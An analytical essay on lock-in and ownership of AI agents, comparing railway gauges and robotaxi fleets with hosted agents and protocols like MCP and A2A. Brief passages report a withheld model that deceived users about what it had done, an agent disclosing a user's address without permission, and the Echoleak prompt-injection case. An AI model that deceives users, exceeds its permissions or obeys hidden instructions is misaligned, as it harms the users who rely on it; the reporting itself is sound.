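The size of the installed base matters most when the cost of changing grows with it, as it did in Australia. Puffert simulated this with 256 railways on a grid. Each chose one of two gauges when it was built and could later convert if the benefit of matching other lines exceeded the cost. All the railways ended up with the same gauge in 79% of runs. Halving the conversion cost increased that share to 91%, and raising the cost by 50% reduced the share to 47%.

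In another version, the first railways all used the broad gauge, and then every new builder strongly preferred the narrow one. When the preference changed after 64 railways, the narrow gauge ended up with 57% of the network on average. When it changed after 72, the narrow gauge got only 28%. The exact threshold depends on Puffert's assumptions, but the result shows how suddenly a chance to change course can disappear.

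Divided ownership makes change harder because each owner ignores the benefits to the others. In Puffert's model, when a railway at the edge of the smaller network converts, the other railways together gain as much as it does. If they paid it for that benefit, it could afford twice the conversion cost. Such payments were rare, though in 1866 two American railways paid an Ontario railway to add a third rail. More often, one company acquired lines on both sides of a break in gauge and converted some of them, as the Pennsylvania Railroad did after leasing three routes across Ohio in 1869.

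Applying this to AI agents is an inference, since software is much easier to alter than track. A company that runs a fleet of agents can convert them all at once, as the Pennsylvania Railroad could with its wagons. But it will make only the changes it wants, and a single owner can also keep an unpopular choice going for decades, as the Great Western did. Nobody can order the owners of personal agents to change together, but they may not need to if their agents can follow old and new rules at the same time.

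That would be the equivalent of a third rail, which lets people change over gradually. The hoists at the South's borders made the break in gauge easier to tolerate but did nothing to end it. The South could not easily have used third rails, because the two gauges had to differ by at least eight inches. A service that translates orders between two payment schemes for a fee would be like a hoist, and its owner would profit from keeping the schemes apart. A checkout that accepts both schemes would be more like a third rail, and shops could drop either one later.

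A coordinator can speed up a change that everyone wants, but it may keep the financial gains. If card companies agreed on common rules for agents, shops and families might get reliable payments but still pay the same fees, much as southern shippers paid the old prices for the new through trains. A coordinator can also choose badly if it acts too soon. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planning of Britain's railways in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network than wasteful competition did, because few people then understood what railways would be used for. This suggests a coordinator for agents would be more useful for repairing a standard after some years of experience than for choosing one now.

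Contracts with agent companies could create a problem like the one with the coal wagons. A shop might promise an agent company indefinite access to its checkout, with compensation if the shop ever changes the system. Like the wagon owners' protections, the promise could be reasonable at the start, when the company needs some assurance before it invests. Twenty years later, though, anyone who wanted to replace the system would have to buy the company out. An expiry date would give the company time to recover its investment without leaving whoever runs the shop next to pay the compensation.

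None of this would help if, as with reactors, nobody knew whether the alternative was better. If nearly all the money and experience go into fleets, personally owned agents may look worse in ten years simply because few people have worked on them. Large trials of owned agents would be expensive, but they are the only way to get the comparison that Cowan lacked for reactors.

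## Owned cars and robotaxi fleets

Researchers who study self-driving cars are comparing privately owned cars with company fleets while either could still prevail. Cowan could not make a similar comparison for light-water reactors, because nobody had fully developed the alternative designs.

### Three arrangements on the same streets

*Shared Roadways, Platforms & Benefits*, by Truslow and Higgins, distinguishes self-driving cars that households would buy for their own use from fleets owned by companies or governments. The Eno Center for Transportation, an American research organisation, published the study in June 2026. The ride-hailing company Lyft helped pay for it, but Eno kept control of the conclusions.

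So far, only the robotaxi fleets operate without a driver. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. Its cars can drive themselves only in areas the company has mapped. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere without supervision.

In San Francisco and Los Angeles, riders order robotaxis and human drivers through separate apps. In Austin and Atlanta, they can get either through Uber, a setup Truslow and Higgins call a hybrid network. This setup has a counterpart to each of the three arrangements for agents. The human drivers mostly own their cars, Waymo owns the robotaxis, and Uber acts as a central coordinator by matching both with riders, though it does not coordinate traffic.

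Coordination could go further in a future described in *Potential impacts of institutional dynamics on the development of automated vehicles* (Schippl, Truffer and Fleischer, 2022), where people book whole journeys through platforms and the platform tells each vehicle which route to take. Public authorities already coordinate traffic more loosely, with signals, lane closures and police officers that every car must obey, whoever owns it.

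People who own self-driving cars may not fully control them. Truslow and Higgins expect owners to need subscriptions for digital maps and for remote help when the car gets stuck. A household that stopped paying might keep the car but lose the self-driving. That household would be in much the same position as a family whose home agent depends on a company's model.

### Where path dependence could begin

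Schippl and colleagues studied what could push self-driving cars toward private ownership or shared services before either became hard to reverse. They assumed that habits and expectations hold a transport system in place as firmly as laws do. They examined how much money and effort people think it normal to spend on having a car, how they use cars in daily life, and what they expect city planners to do for drivers. For each, they collected German data, mainly from a 2017 national travel survey, and sorted it into signs that attachment to cars was weakening or growing.

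The evidence was mixed. In large cities 40% of households had no car, and younger people there seemed less attached to cars than before. But outside urban areas more than 90% of households had a car, and older people were driving more. Germany had about 24,000 shared cars, compared with 43 million in private households.

Schippl and colleagues then wrote two scenarios for the next 10 to 20 years. In the first, people get used to ordering transport by phone. As fewer of them own cars, voters accept less parking and more spending on public transport, which improves the alternatives to owning a car. Many people never get a driving licence, so they would find it hard to go back. In the second, fear of infection, terrorism and misuse of data keeps people in their own cars. Public transport loses passengers, then public support and funding, and the worse service sends more people to their cars.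 Cities also spread out, which makes a car harder to do without.

These loops are plausible, but the method can't show how strong they are or which scenario is more likely. Schippl and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions. Most of their data also describe attitudes to ordinary cars, from before many people had seen a robotaxi.

Schippl and colleagues recommend acting before self-driving cars are common, while habits are still forming. Governments could improve the alternatives to private cars now and make private cars less attractive. Germany had already changed its traffic law to support self-driving vehicles in public transport. Schippl and colleagues hope for "a sort of sustainable lock-in", which is nearly the opposite of David's advice to keep options open. Their approach makes sense only if planners are confident about which outcome is better, because the feedback loops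 that would lock in a good choice would also make a mistake hard to undo.

Milakis and Seibert (2024), in *The illusion of the shared electric automated mobility transition*, think the outcome is much less open. They expect private motoring to absorb self-driving technology, as it is absorbing electric motors, unless a climate breakdown, an energy crisis or a major political shift intervenes. Carmakers have little to gain financially from shared rides, many people like having their own car, and governments would lose tax revenue. Milakis and Seibert built their model before reviewing the relevant literature, and they did not search systematically, so they may have missed evidence against it. Still, they are right that self-driving cars will enter a market where ownership has been normal for generations.

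### When owning a car is cheaper

In *Fully automated vehicles*, Wadud and Mattioli (2021) calculated what the journeys made by each of 7,360 cars in England's National Travel Survey would cost in an ordinary car, an owned self-driving car, a robotaxi used alone and a robotaxi shared with strangers.

In their average figures for petrol and diesel vehicles, an ordinary car costs 54p a mile, an owned self-driving car 62p and a private robotaxi ride 69p. They also count the time spent driving, which they value at 37p a mile. They assume that being able to work or rest would reduce this cost by 40% in an owned self-driving car but only 20% in a robotaxi, because owners can fit out the interior to suit themselves. With time included, the totals are 91p for the ordinary car, 84p for the owned self-driving car and 99p for the robotaxi. A shared ride comes to about 85p. With totals this close, the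 cheapest option depends on how far a household drives, how old its car is and how much its time is worth.

The table shows the percentage of cars for which owning, whether or not the car drives itself, is cheaper than using robotaxis. In the last column, all the self-driving vehicles are electric and the ordinary cars are unchanged.

| Assumptions | Petrol and diesel | Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67% | 54% |
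| Each robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year, not 40,000 | 54% | 33% |
| Self-driving equipment adds £10,000 to a car's price, not £5,000 | 68% | 54% |
| Travel time is more useful in all self-driving vehicles | 69% | 57% |
| Relying on robotaxis costs £500 a year in inconvenience | 78% | 69% |

Even in the test that most favours robotaxis, owning is cheaper for a third of cars. But these results depend heavily on the value of time. When Wadud and Mattioli counted only money and compared ordinary cars with heavily used, shared electric robotaxis, the robotaxis were cheaper for 77% of cars. Nobody knows yet how well people will use their time in self-driving cars, so the advantage of ownership is less certain than it appears from the percentages.

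The second row of the table suggests an increasing return. If more people use robotaxis, each one can spend more of the day carrying passengers, which lowers the cost of a ride and attracts more people. But Wadud and Mattioli caution that using a smaller fleet more intensively would also mean longer waits and higher prices at busy times. The savings also vary a lot between households. In the baseline for petrol and diesel vehicles, robotaxis are cheaper for 48% of cars in inner London but only 29% in rural areas. Both arrangements could survive, as in Arthur's model when returns level off early.

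Cost isn't the only consideration. *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* (Soto, Nazari and Noruzoliaee, 2023) analysed a survey of 3,723 Californians and found that the preference for owning a self-driving car over hailing one was most closely tied to how much people expected to enjoy it. But surveys predict behaviour poorly, especially for products people have never used. In the data that Schippl and colleagues collected, 56% of Germans said they would pay more for transport that was much better for the environment, yet SUVs, off-roaders and vans made up over a quarter of new cars, and their share was growing.

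### Traffic and drivers' pay

Americans use private cars about 40 times as much as taxis and ride-hailing, so Truslow and Higgins expect owned self-driving cars to change traffic far more than robotaxis will. Robotaxis mostly replace rides with human drivers, though they also add empty trips. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's cars in California drove 46% of their miles without a passenger, though the share fell as ridership grew. Estimates of the empty share for human ride-hailing drivers range from 20% to more than 40%.

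An owned self-driving car could take its owner to work and then drive home empty to avoid paying for parking. A fleet operator, by contrast, loses money on empty miles and would try to reduce them. Ownership could therefore be cheaper for each household and still make traffic worse for everyone. Wadud and Mattioli's comparison doesn't account for this added traffic.

Robotaxis already seem to be affecting drivers' pay. Between July 2024 and July 2025, pay per trip for American ride-hailing drivers rose by 3.5%, but it fell in three of the four robotaxi cities that Truslow and Higgins examined and rose by only 0.4% in the fourth, Los Angeles. Drivers' trips per hour fell sharply in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where robotaxis had a separate app, but rose in Austin and Phoenix, where Uber offered both robotaxis and human drivers.

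Truslow and Higgins conclude that hybrid networks are better for drivers. That conclusion would suit Lyft, and four cities are weak evidence for it. They acknowledge that Waymo had arrived in Austin more recently, and that its market share was much smaller in Austin and Phoenix than in San Francisco.

They have a stronger argument that the mixture of robotaxis and human drivers could last. A fleet big enough for Friday night would be partly idle on Tuesday morning, and the company would still have to pay for it. Human drivers come out when fares rise and do something else when they fall, so it makes sense for robotaxis to serve the steady demand and for people to cover the peaks. This could change if households buy self-driving cars and rent them out at busy times, since those cars would compete with human drivers for the peak trips.

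Hybrid networks also affect which companies could become entrenched. A new robotaxi company can reach Uber's customers without attracting its own, so starting early gives any single fleet less of an advantage. But the platform becomes harder for both fleets and drivers to avoid.

Some early laws could favour one arrangement by accident. Truslow and Higgins report that policymakers in many places now drafting their first rules assume that a single company owns the cars, runs the fleet and controls the app. Such rules may not fit a hybrid network. But they can be changed, and every state with early robotaxi services has already updated its original rules.

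Owned self-driving cars will probably arrive much later than fleets. According to a forecast that Truslow and Higgins cite, cars that can drive themselves anywhere are unlikely to be on sale before 2035, and most households keep their cars for years. Such forecasts have a poor record. In 2016 the consulting firm McKinsey thought that fully self-driving cars might make up 15% of sales by 2030. If owned cars do arrive that late, cities could spend a decade designing permits, kerb space and charging points around fleets, much as filling stations spread before most Americans had the electricity to charge a car.

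### How Waymo stopped its cars

In May 2026, videos showed Waymo cars driving through construction zones on freeways. The company took its cars off freeways, updated their software and was about to bring them back at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. No one was hurt. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

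California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order applied only in California, but the company stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

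On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The other concerned closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November Waymo had no fix for it and was keeping its cars off freeways.

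A fleet operator can therefore stop every car within a day, but finding out what is wrong may take much longer. The cars run similar software, so they can all make the same mistake, and an update can fail in all of them. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are looking into a possible case. In late 2025 Waymo sent out an update meant to make its cars wait for stopped school buses, but most of the known violations happened after the company reported that the update was in place.

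California could act quickly partly because people had other ways to travel. A regulator would find it harder to stop a fleet that most of a city relied on. During a large power cut in San Francisco, robotaxis needed confirmation that the traffic lights were out, and Waymo's remote staff could not handle all the requests. Human drivers treated the junctions as four-way stops. Keeping some human drivers on the road therefore makes it easier to stop the robotaxis when something goes wrong.

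Carmakers can update cars that other people own, but they may need the owners' cooperation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them software over the air to add safeguards to Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. When the federal safety regulator reviewed the recall in April 2024, it noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Owners can therefore refuse bad updates as well as ones that protect other people on the road.

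### What applies to software agents

The lessons about updates apply most directly to AI agents. A company that runs shopping agents could stop all of them from using a particular shop within minutes, as Waymo stopped its freeway rides. But one bad update could also affect every customer. People who run their own agents would avoid that shared failure if they used different software, but some would never install an important fix.

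Liability is also clearer with a robotaxi, because one company owns the car, runs the software and answers to the regulator. If an owned self-driving car makes a mistake, the owner, the manufacturer and the supplier of the maps might all blame one another. Wadud and Mattioli cite an estimate that about 70% of a car insurance premium covers the human driver, and somebody will have to take on whatever remains of that risk when there is no driver. A family that owns its AI agent could have the same trouble working out who is responsible when the agent orders the wrong thing. If shops and insurers prefer to deal with one responsible company, fleet-operated agents could gain an early lead even if they don't work any better.

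Fleets of AI agents can pool what they learn, as robotaxi fleets do, but what they learn in one place may not be enough in the next. A robotaxi company has to map each new city before it can offer rides there, and an agent company may likewise have to learn how each new shop works.

The economic advantage of keeping a vehicle busy applies more to the computers that run agents than to the agents themselves. A $30,000 computer for running a large model at home would sit idle for most of the day, like a parked car, while a company can share its machines among many customers. Many people pay for idle cars because they like having one ready, and some may feel the same about computers. Unlike car owners, agent owners can also compromise by keeping the software and memory at home and paying for a hosted model only when they use it.

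Software agents have no close equivalent to roads, parking and city layout. The strongest feedback loops in Schippl and colleagues' scenarios involve transport budgets and urban sprawl, which take decades to reverse. Cars also stay in use for years after something better appears, whereas a family could replace its agent in an afternoon if its data and accounts moved with it.

Milakis and Seibert expect people to own self-driving cars largely because they already own cars. Habit also matters for software agents, but it may favour fleet-operated ones, because most people already keep their email and photographs on a company's servers.

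## Who controls today's agents, and how easily users can switch

Meta had a huge audience long before it launched its agent, Muse. Its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, average 3.64 billion users a day. On 21 October 2026, about six weeks after the launch, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). This is a fast start, but people often sign up for a free product and never go back to it. Someone who has told Muse nothing can leave without losing anything, so the number of accounts is a better measure of Meta's reach than of lock-in.

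### Control of each layer

OpenAI launched a competitor, Dots, on 29 September. Each agent, or dot, runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. At first, only paying customers could have one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

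Muse and Dots are fleet-operated, while OpenClaw on a home computer comes close to personal ownership. The table shows who besides the user can change or withdraw each layer of the three agents.

| Layer | Muse | Dots | OpenClaw at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Meta | OpenAI | The model's maker, if the model is hosted; otherwise nobody |
| Running software | Meta | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Memory | Meta | OpenAI | Nobody |
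| Credentials | Meta and each connected service | OpenAI and each connected service | Each connected service |
| Payment | Meta, the payment company and the shop | OpenAI, the payment company and the shop | The payment company and the shop |
| Device | Apple or Google, on a phone | Apple or Google, on a phone | Nobody, unless the owner reaches it through a phone app |

Users of Muse and Dots have the least say over the model. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, notes that many of the most popular AI apps use a model made by the app's own developer, which also sells that model to other firms. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI decided to hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns about its behaviour. Among other faults, the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Customers had no part in the decision, though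 most would probably have agreed with it.

Users have more control over credentials. Meta stores passwords so that Muse can use them without seeing them, and users can disconnect a service at any time. Payments go through Link, Stripe's payment wallet, which creates a card number for a single purchase and hides the real one. Link also covers lost or damaged goods on eligible purchases. Muse was the first AI agent to get this cover, so users who switch agents might lose it.

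Shops can shut out any of the three agents. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly, and is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, has instead integrated its checkout with Muse. In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, the technology writer John Battelle (2026) expects Amazon and Meta to reach a deal eventually and split the profits. A family that runs its own agent has no profits to offer Amazon, so it would have to rely on whatever access Amazon gives everyone.

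Owning the agent also doesn't help much on phones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* that for more than fifteen years Apple's and Google's app stores have controlled how people find apps, log in and pay. Apple's new Siri can fetch a user's information from other companies' apps, and Battelle says no other company's agent has this access. In July 2026, European regulators ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services, as Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*.

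### The case for letting a company run the agent

Cost is the simplest reason to choose a hosted agent. Muse is free for most of what people need, while running a capable model at home is expensive. An owner who pays for a hosted model instead still has to set up the agent, install updates and check that the backups work. If the home computer loses power while the family is on holiday, the agent stops. Muse requires no technical experience and keeps working after its user closes the app.

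Security may matter more than cost. OpenClaw users can install add-ons from a public collection called ClawHub, where researchers found 341 designed to steal users' data. Claw Times takes this figure from a Tech Policy Press analysis. The analysis also warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack the agent that reads it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes the Echoleak case, in which an email with hidden instructions got an agent to reveal private details from earlier conversations. Hosted agents face such attacks too, but a company has full-time staff to look for them and can fix every customer's agent at once, whereas most families running their own agents would never learn that they had been attacked.

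Companies can also build in limits that an agent's users might not think of. When a dot does research that nobody asked for, it can only read, so it can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Further actions go through separate checks, and purchases need the user's approval.

These protections don't prevent every mistake. Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. Meta also had human contractors handle calls for Muse in an internal experiment, but ended it after employees objected on privacy grounds. A company's agent exposes a family's information to more strangers, even if the company protects it better than the family could.

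Where the data is kept also limits what encryption can do. New America notes that end-to-end encryption, which keeps a messaging company from reading its customers' messages, stops protecting a message once an agent has to read it. If the agent and its model both run at home, the readable text stays there. A hosted agent puts that text on the company's machines, although Meta's promised version with a key that only the user holds should narrow this gap.

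The main argument for ownership is about whose interests the agent serves. Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This gives Meta a reason to make Muse good at shopping, but also to favor shops that pay Meta more and to encourage people to buy things they don't need. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks how someone booking a flight could know whether an agent found the best fare or charged them more and kept the difference. It recommends that AI agents doing the work of human agents owe their clients the same legal duties.

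Meta says that it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems and that users can opt out of having their data train its models. Battelle doubts that Muse will stay free of advertising, given how Meta earns its money. He could be wrong, but families would have trouble checking, because they see only the offers that the agent shows them.

For most families today, a hosted agent is probably safer than one they run themselves. Running their own would protect them from a company's conflicts of interest, but they would have to deal with malicious add-ons and missed updates. None of the benefits of hosting depends on making it hard to leave, though. Meta could run the software, fix its faults and guard the passwords just as well if users could take a complete, usable copy of their agent's memory to a competitor.

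### Agents tied to products people already own

Google, Microsoft and Meta can offer their agents to people who already use their other products. Colville thinks this is the most likely way for a few firms to dominate the market. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, and draws on its report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026).

Colville supports the argument by listing each company's products and sorting them by how they help its assistant. One way is to steer users toward the company's own services. The other is to share data with the assistant or connect with it in a way that outsiders can't match. A product can do both or neither. The list has 29 Google products, including Android, Gmail and Google Flights, and 18 Microsoft products, including Windows, Word, Teams and LinkedIn. Meta's advantage is visible in Muse, which people can use inside WhatsApp.

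The counts help show how much of daily life these companies reach, but they are weak evidence of lock-in. The totals include every product examined, even any classed as "neither", so they could overstate the number of ties. They give Google Hotels the same weight as Android. They also don't measure how many people chose an agent because of a tie, or how many would have chosen it anyway.

Meta's treatment of WhatsApp is stronger evidence because the company used a product people already relied on to keep out competitors, rather than just making its own assistant convenient. Claw Times reports that Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own until competition authorities in Italy and the European Union imposed interim measures. Tech Policy Press added that a platform could get the same result with less scrutiny by never admitting outsiders.

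*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group usually sceptical of tighter competition rules, argues that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) rests on a view of digital markets centred on Big Tech, which AI may soon make outdated. It accepts that concerns about the established companies remain important. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, finds the law well suited to stopping phone makers and other platforms from shutting out agents in the near term, but expresses more concern that agents could later become gatekeepers themselves.

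Battelle, a critic of these companies, gives a good reason to expect some disruption. Agents don't look at advertisements, which threatens Google and Meta, and they are good at finding low prices, which threatens Amazon. They can also work across different devices, which makes it easier to leave Apple. Controlling a device doesn't guarantee success either. Siri has better access to the iPhone than any competitor, yet Colville wrote in November 2026 that Apple was still struggling to make it workable.

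Even if new companies displace the old ones, people may still use fleets. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicted that the first successful agents would belong to established platforms or to companies hoping to replace them, partly because people find familiar platforms convenient and platforms can buy or obstruct new competitors. It also suggested that agents could change who leads the platform economy without changing its structure. So far this prediction has held up well. OpenAI has no phone or social network on the scale of its rivals', but Dots gives users no more ownership than Muse does.

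### Switching models is easier than switching agents

ChatGPT's early lead among AI assistants has begun to shrink. Its market share fell from more than half at the start of 2026 to 46.4% by 31 May, according to Sensor Tower data (reported in Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes that prices for AI models have fallen and that companies have repeatedly overtaken one another in capability, but it still sees serious structural risks to competition in AI as a whole.

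A falling share doesn't prove that users are switching. Suppose ChatGPT had 50 of 100 users and kept them all. If eight new users then chose other assistants, its share would drop to about 46%. The Sensor Tower figures also predate the consumer agents released since mid-2026, so they mostly cover chatbots, which store less about their users and have fewer permissions that users would lose by switching.

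Better evidence of switching comes from software developers. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to models from many companies. New models gained users quickly, and their use stabilized within weeks. Some models mainly took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new demand. Many apps used several models at once, a practice called multihoming. Fradkin still concluded that models differ enough for their makers to keep some customers and some power over prices.

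These developers had chosen a marketplace built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than most developers. But changing models is also easy because an app usually keeps its own records and sends the model everything it needs to know with each request. The app can send its next request to a different company's model and still have its customer list, instructions and past conversations. Developers do have to test the new model, since it may respond differently.

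With a hosted agent, by contrast, the company keeps the records as well as the model. New America says an agent needs more than a model, including memory that lasts between sessions, credentials for other services and a lasting profile of its user. It describes an agent's memory as often "fragmentary, persistent, and invisible". Users can't ask for a copy of something they don't know the agent has stored. Muse's log of its actions helps, but such a log doesn't necessarily show everything an agent has learned.

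The OECD finds something similar among businesses. Modular AI tools can help small firms grow, but its analysts warn that competition may weaken where systems from different makers don't work together. Evidence that developers change models freely is therefore reassuring for people who run OpenClaw, who can do the same, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether someone who has used Muse for years would move to Dots.

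### Leaving after two years

Nobody has used Muse or Dots for two years yet, so this example is hypothetical. A family has a dot that orders its groceries, books appointments and keeps track of school letters. When another company releases a better agent, the family decides to switch.

OpenAI lets people request a copy of their ChatGPT history. The family can give this copy to the new agent, which may be able to work out many of their preferences from it. But somebody still has to reconnect the new agent to everything the old one could use.

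| What the family has | What it has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of conversations | Export them and pass them to the new agent | 1 hour |
| Access to 15 services | Grant access again, at 10 minutes each | 2.5 hours |
| 20 recurring tasks | Set up and check each one again, at 15 minutes each | 5 hours |
| 70 past corrections | Repeat the 20 that the new agent can't find in the conversations, at 6 minutes each | 2 hours |

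The whole move takes ten and a half hours. If the new agent saves the family 15 minutes more each week than the old one, they get that time back in 42 weeks. If it saves only two minutes more, they need about six years. A family in this position would tolerate a slightly worse agent for a long time but would have good reason to leave a much worse one. Similarly, typists might keep QWERTY but would probably not keep a keyboard that halved their speed.

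Some things can't be transferred to a new agent. The old agent may have inferred that the family never cooks on Thursdays, even though no conversation mentions it. The family also loses its sense of when to trust the agent. After two years, they know that it handles groceries well but is unreliable around school holidays, and they will have to learn the new agent's weak points from its mistakes.

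Running both agents for a month would make the change safer. The new one could suggest orders while the old one continued to place them, so the family wouldn't get two deliveries of milk. The new agent could also find two years of receipts in the family's email, but only if the email provider gave it access. A tie between an agent and another product, such as email, could therefore make switching harder even when the agent's maker allows exports.

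An OpenClaw owner who moved to different software could copy the memory as text files. That would save some of the time spent on exports and corrections, but the owner would still have to check the recurring tasks and probably log in to many services again. More importantly, the owner seldom needs to move, because they can replace a model that gets worse and keep the memory, tasks and connections. A dot's user who dislikes a new model can only complain to OpenAI or leave all of those behind.

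Switching agents probably won't keep getting harder at the same rate for decades. An agent learns a lot about a family in its first year, but children outgrow their dislikes, shops close and people move house. By the tenth year, much of what it learned in the second is useless. An agent's memory can delay a switch, but a family could rebuild the useful part in much less than ten years. The permissions people give their agents could keep growing for longer if agents take over more of their dealings with banks, doctors and government offices.

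Firms have more to lose from switching than families do. OpenAI offers specialised dots for organisations, which they can also deploy through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. A company with 200 such agents would have to retest its billing, contracts and customer service before it could safely rely on a replacement. It could spread the work over many months and have a specialist do it once for everyone, so the work per person might be less than in a family. But one department might be unable to switch until others had, because their agents pass work to one another.

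Employers may also decide what people can take with them from an agent they use through work. OpenAI, for example, lets members of its education accounts export their conversations only when an administrator enables it. A student can keep the exported conversations for reference in a personal account. If workplace agents follow the same practice, an employee who changes jobs could lose years of an agent's memory even if the agent's developer allows exports.

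### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Large customers can be just as uneasy about a provider's control. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic asked it for assurances that they would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

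The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority agreed, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The underlying concern is reasonable, because armed forces plan around their equipment and a supplier that can change how a model behaves could disrupt an operation even if it meant well. This is true even if the supplier's current restrictions are sensible, because it could add others later.

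Anthropic's position also has support. It had asked for limits on two uses that many people consider dangerous, and a company may decline to sell its product for uses it objects to. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

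The argument that persuaded the appeals court would apply to nearly every hosted model. Pearl notes that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in March 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic. This shows that a powerful customer can find another provider quickly. But OpenAI can also change its models, so switching providers wouldn't by itself remove the risk the government described. To remove it, the Pentagon would need a model it could run unchanged on its own machines, or a contract that limited what the provider could change.

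Both remedies have drawbacks. A customer that freezes its model misses the provider's fixes for dangerous faults unless it tests and installs them itself. The Pentagon can hire people to do this and negotiate its own terms. A family using Muse can do neither, so its main protection against unwanted changes is the ability to leave.

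## Agent protocols, portable data and rights of access

A family can leave Muse more easily if its next agent works with the same calendar, shops and bank. Two protocols, or shared rules for exchanging data between programs, now cover much of that connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses outside tools and information, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent finds another and gives it work. Anyone may build on either without permission. But neither protocol requires a shop to accept an agent, or an agent's maker to hand over what the agent remembers about the family.

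### One grocery order over two protocols

Before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connection between each agent and each service, so ten agents and a hundred services could need a thousand connections. With MCP, each service runs one server, a program that answers agents' requests, and each agent needs one client to send them, for a total of 110 pieces of software. The server gives the agent a list of tools and describes what each one does and what information it requires.

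Google released A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025. An agent that offers a service publishes a card listing its abilities, its address and how to log in. Other agents can then send it tasks, and it reports whether it has started, needs more information or has finished.

Suppose a family's agent has to restock the kitchen. It connects to an MCP server that holds the pantry list, calls a tool that reports what is left, and finds there is no milk. It checks the calendar through a second MCP server and finds that nobody will be home before six. It then reads the card of a supermarket's agent and sends that agent a task over A2A to deliver twelve items after six for no more than £60.

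The supermarket's agent checks its own stock, perhaps through an MCP server that the family's agent never sees. There is no oat milk, so it asks whether soya milk will do. The family's agent agrees, and the supermarket's agent marks the task as finished and returns a receipt. Payment follows separate rules, such as those the card companies are promoting.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, although its competitor Anthropic had created it. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main development kits. Google had donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, when more than 100 companies supported it.

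These figures probably overstate how much people use the protocols. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, and a company can publicly support A2A without sending any tasks over it. Even so, MCP has spread quickly for a two-year-old standard.

### What an open protocol leaves with the provider

If the family replaces Muse with a dot, the pantry server and the supermarket's agent can stay as they are. Much less of the family's own setup carries over. Neither protocol determines which model an agent runs on, where it keeps its memory or how it chooses between supermarkets. The calendar permission was given to Meta's agent, so the family has to grant it again for the dot. An agent's maker can also decide which MCP servers its customers may connect.

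Reputation may not carry over either. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a restaurant can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google, and that an agent developer could similarly keep its reputation system closed to promote its own agents. A supermarket might trust the family's old agent because it had paid for a hundred orders, but treat the new one as unknown. Chan and colleagues add that companies can design protocols to suit their own finances. For example, a business that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements.

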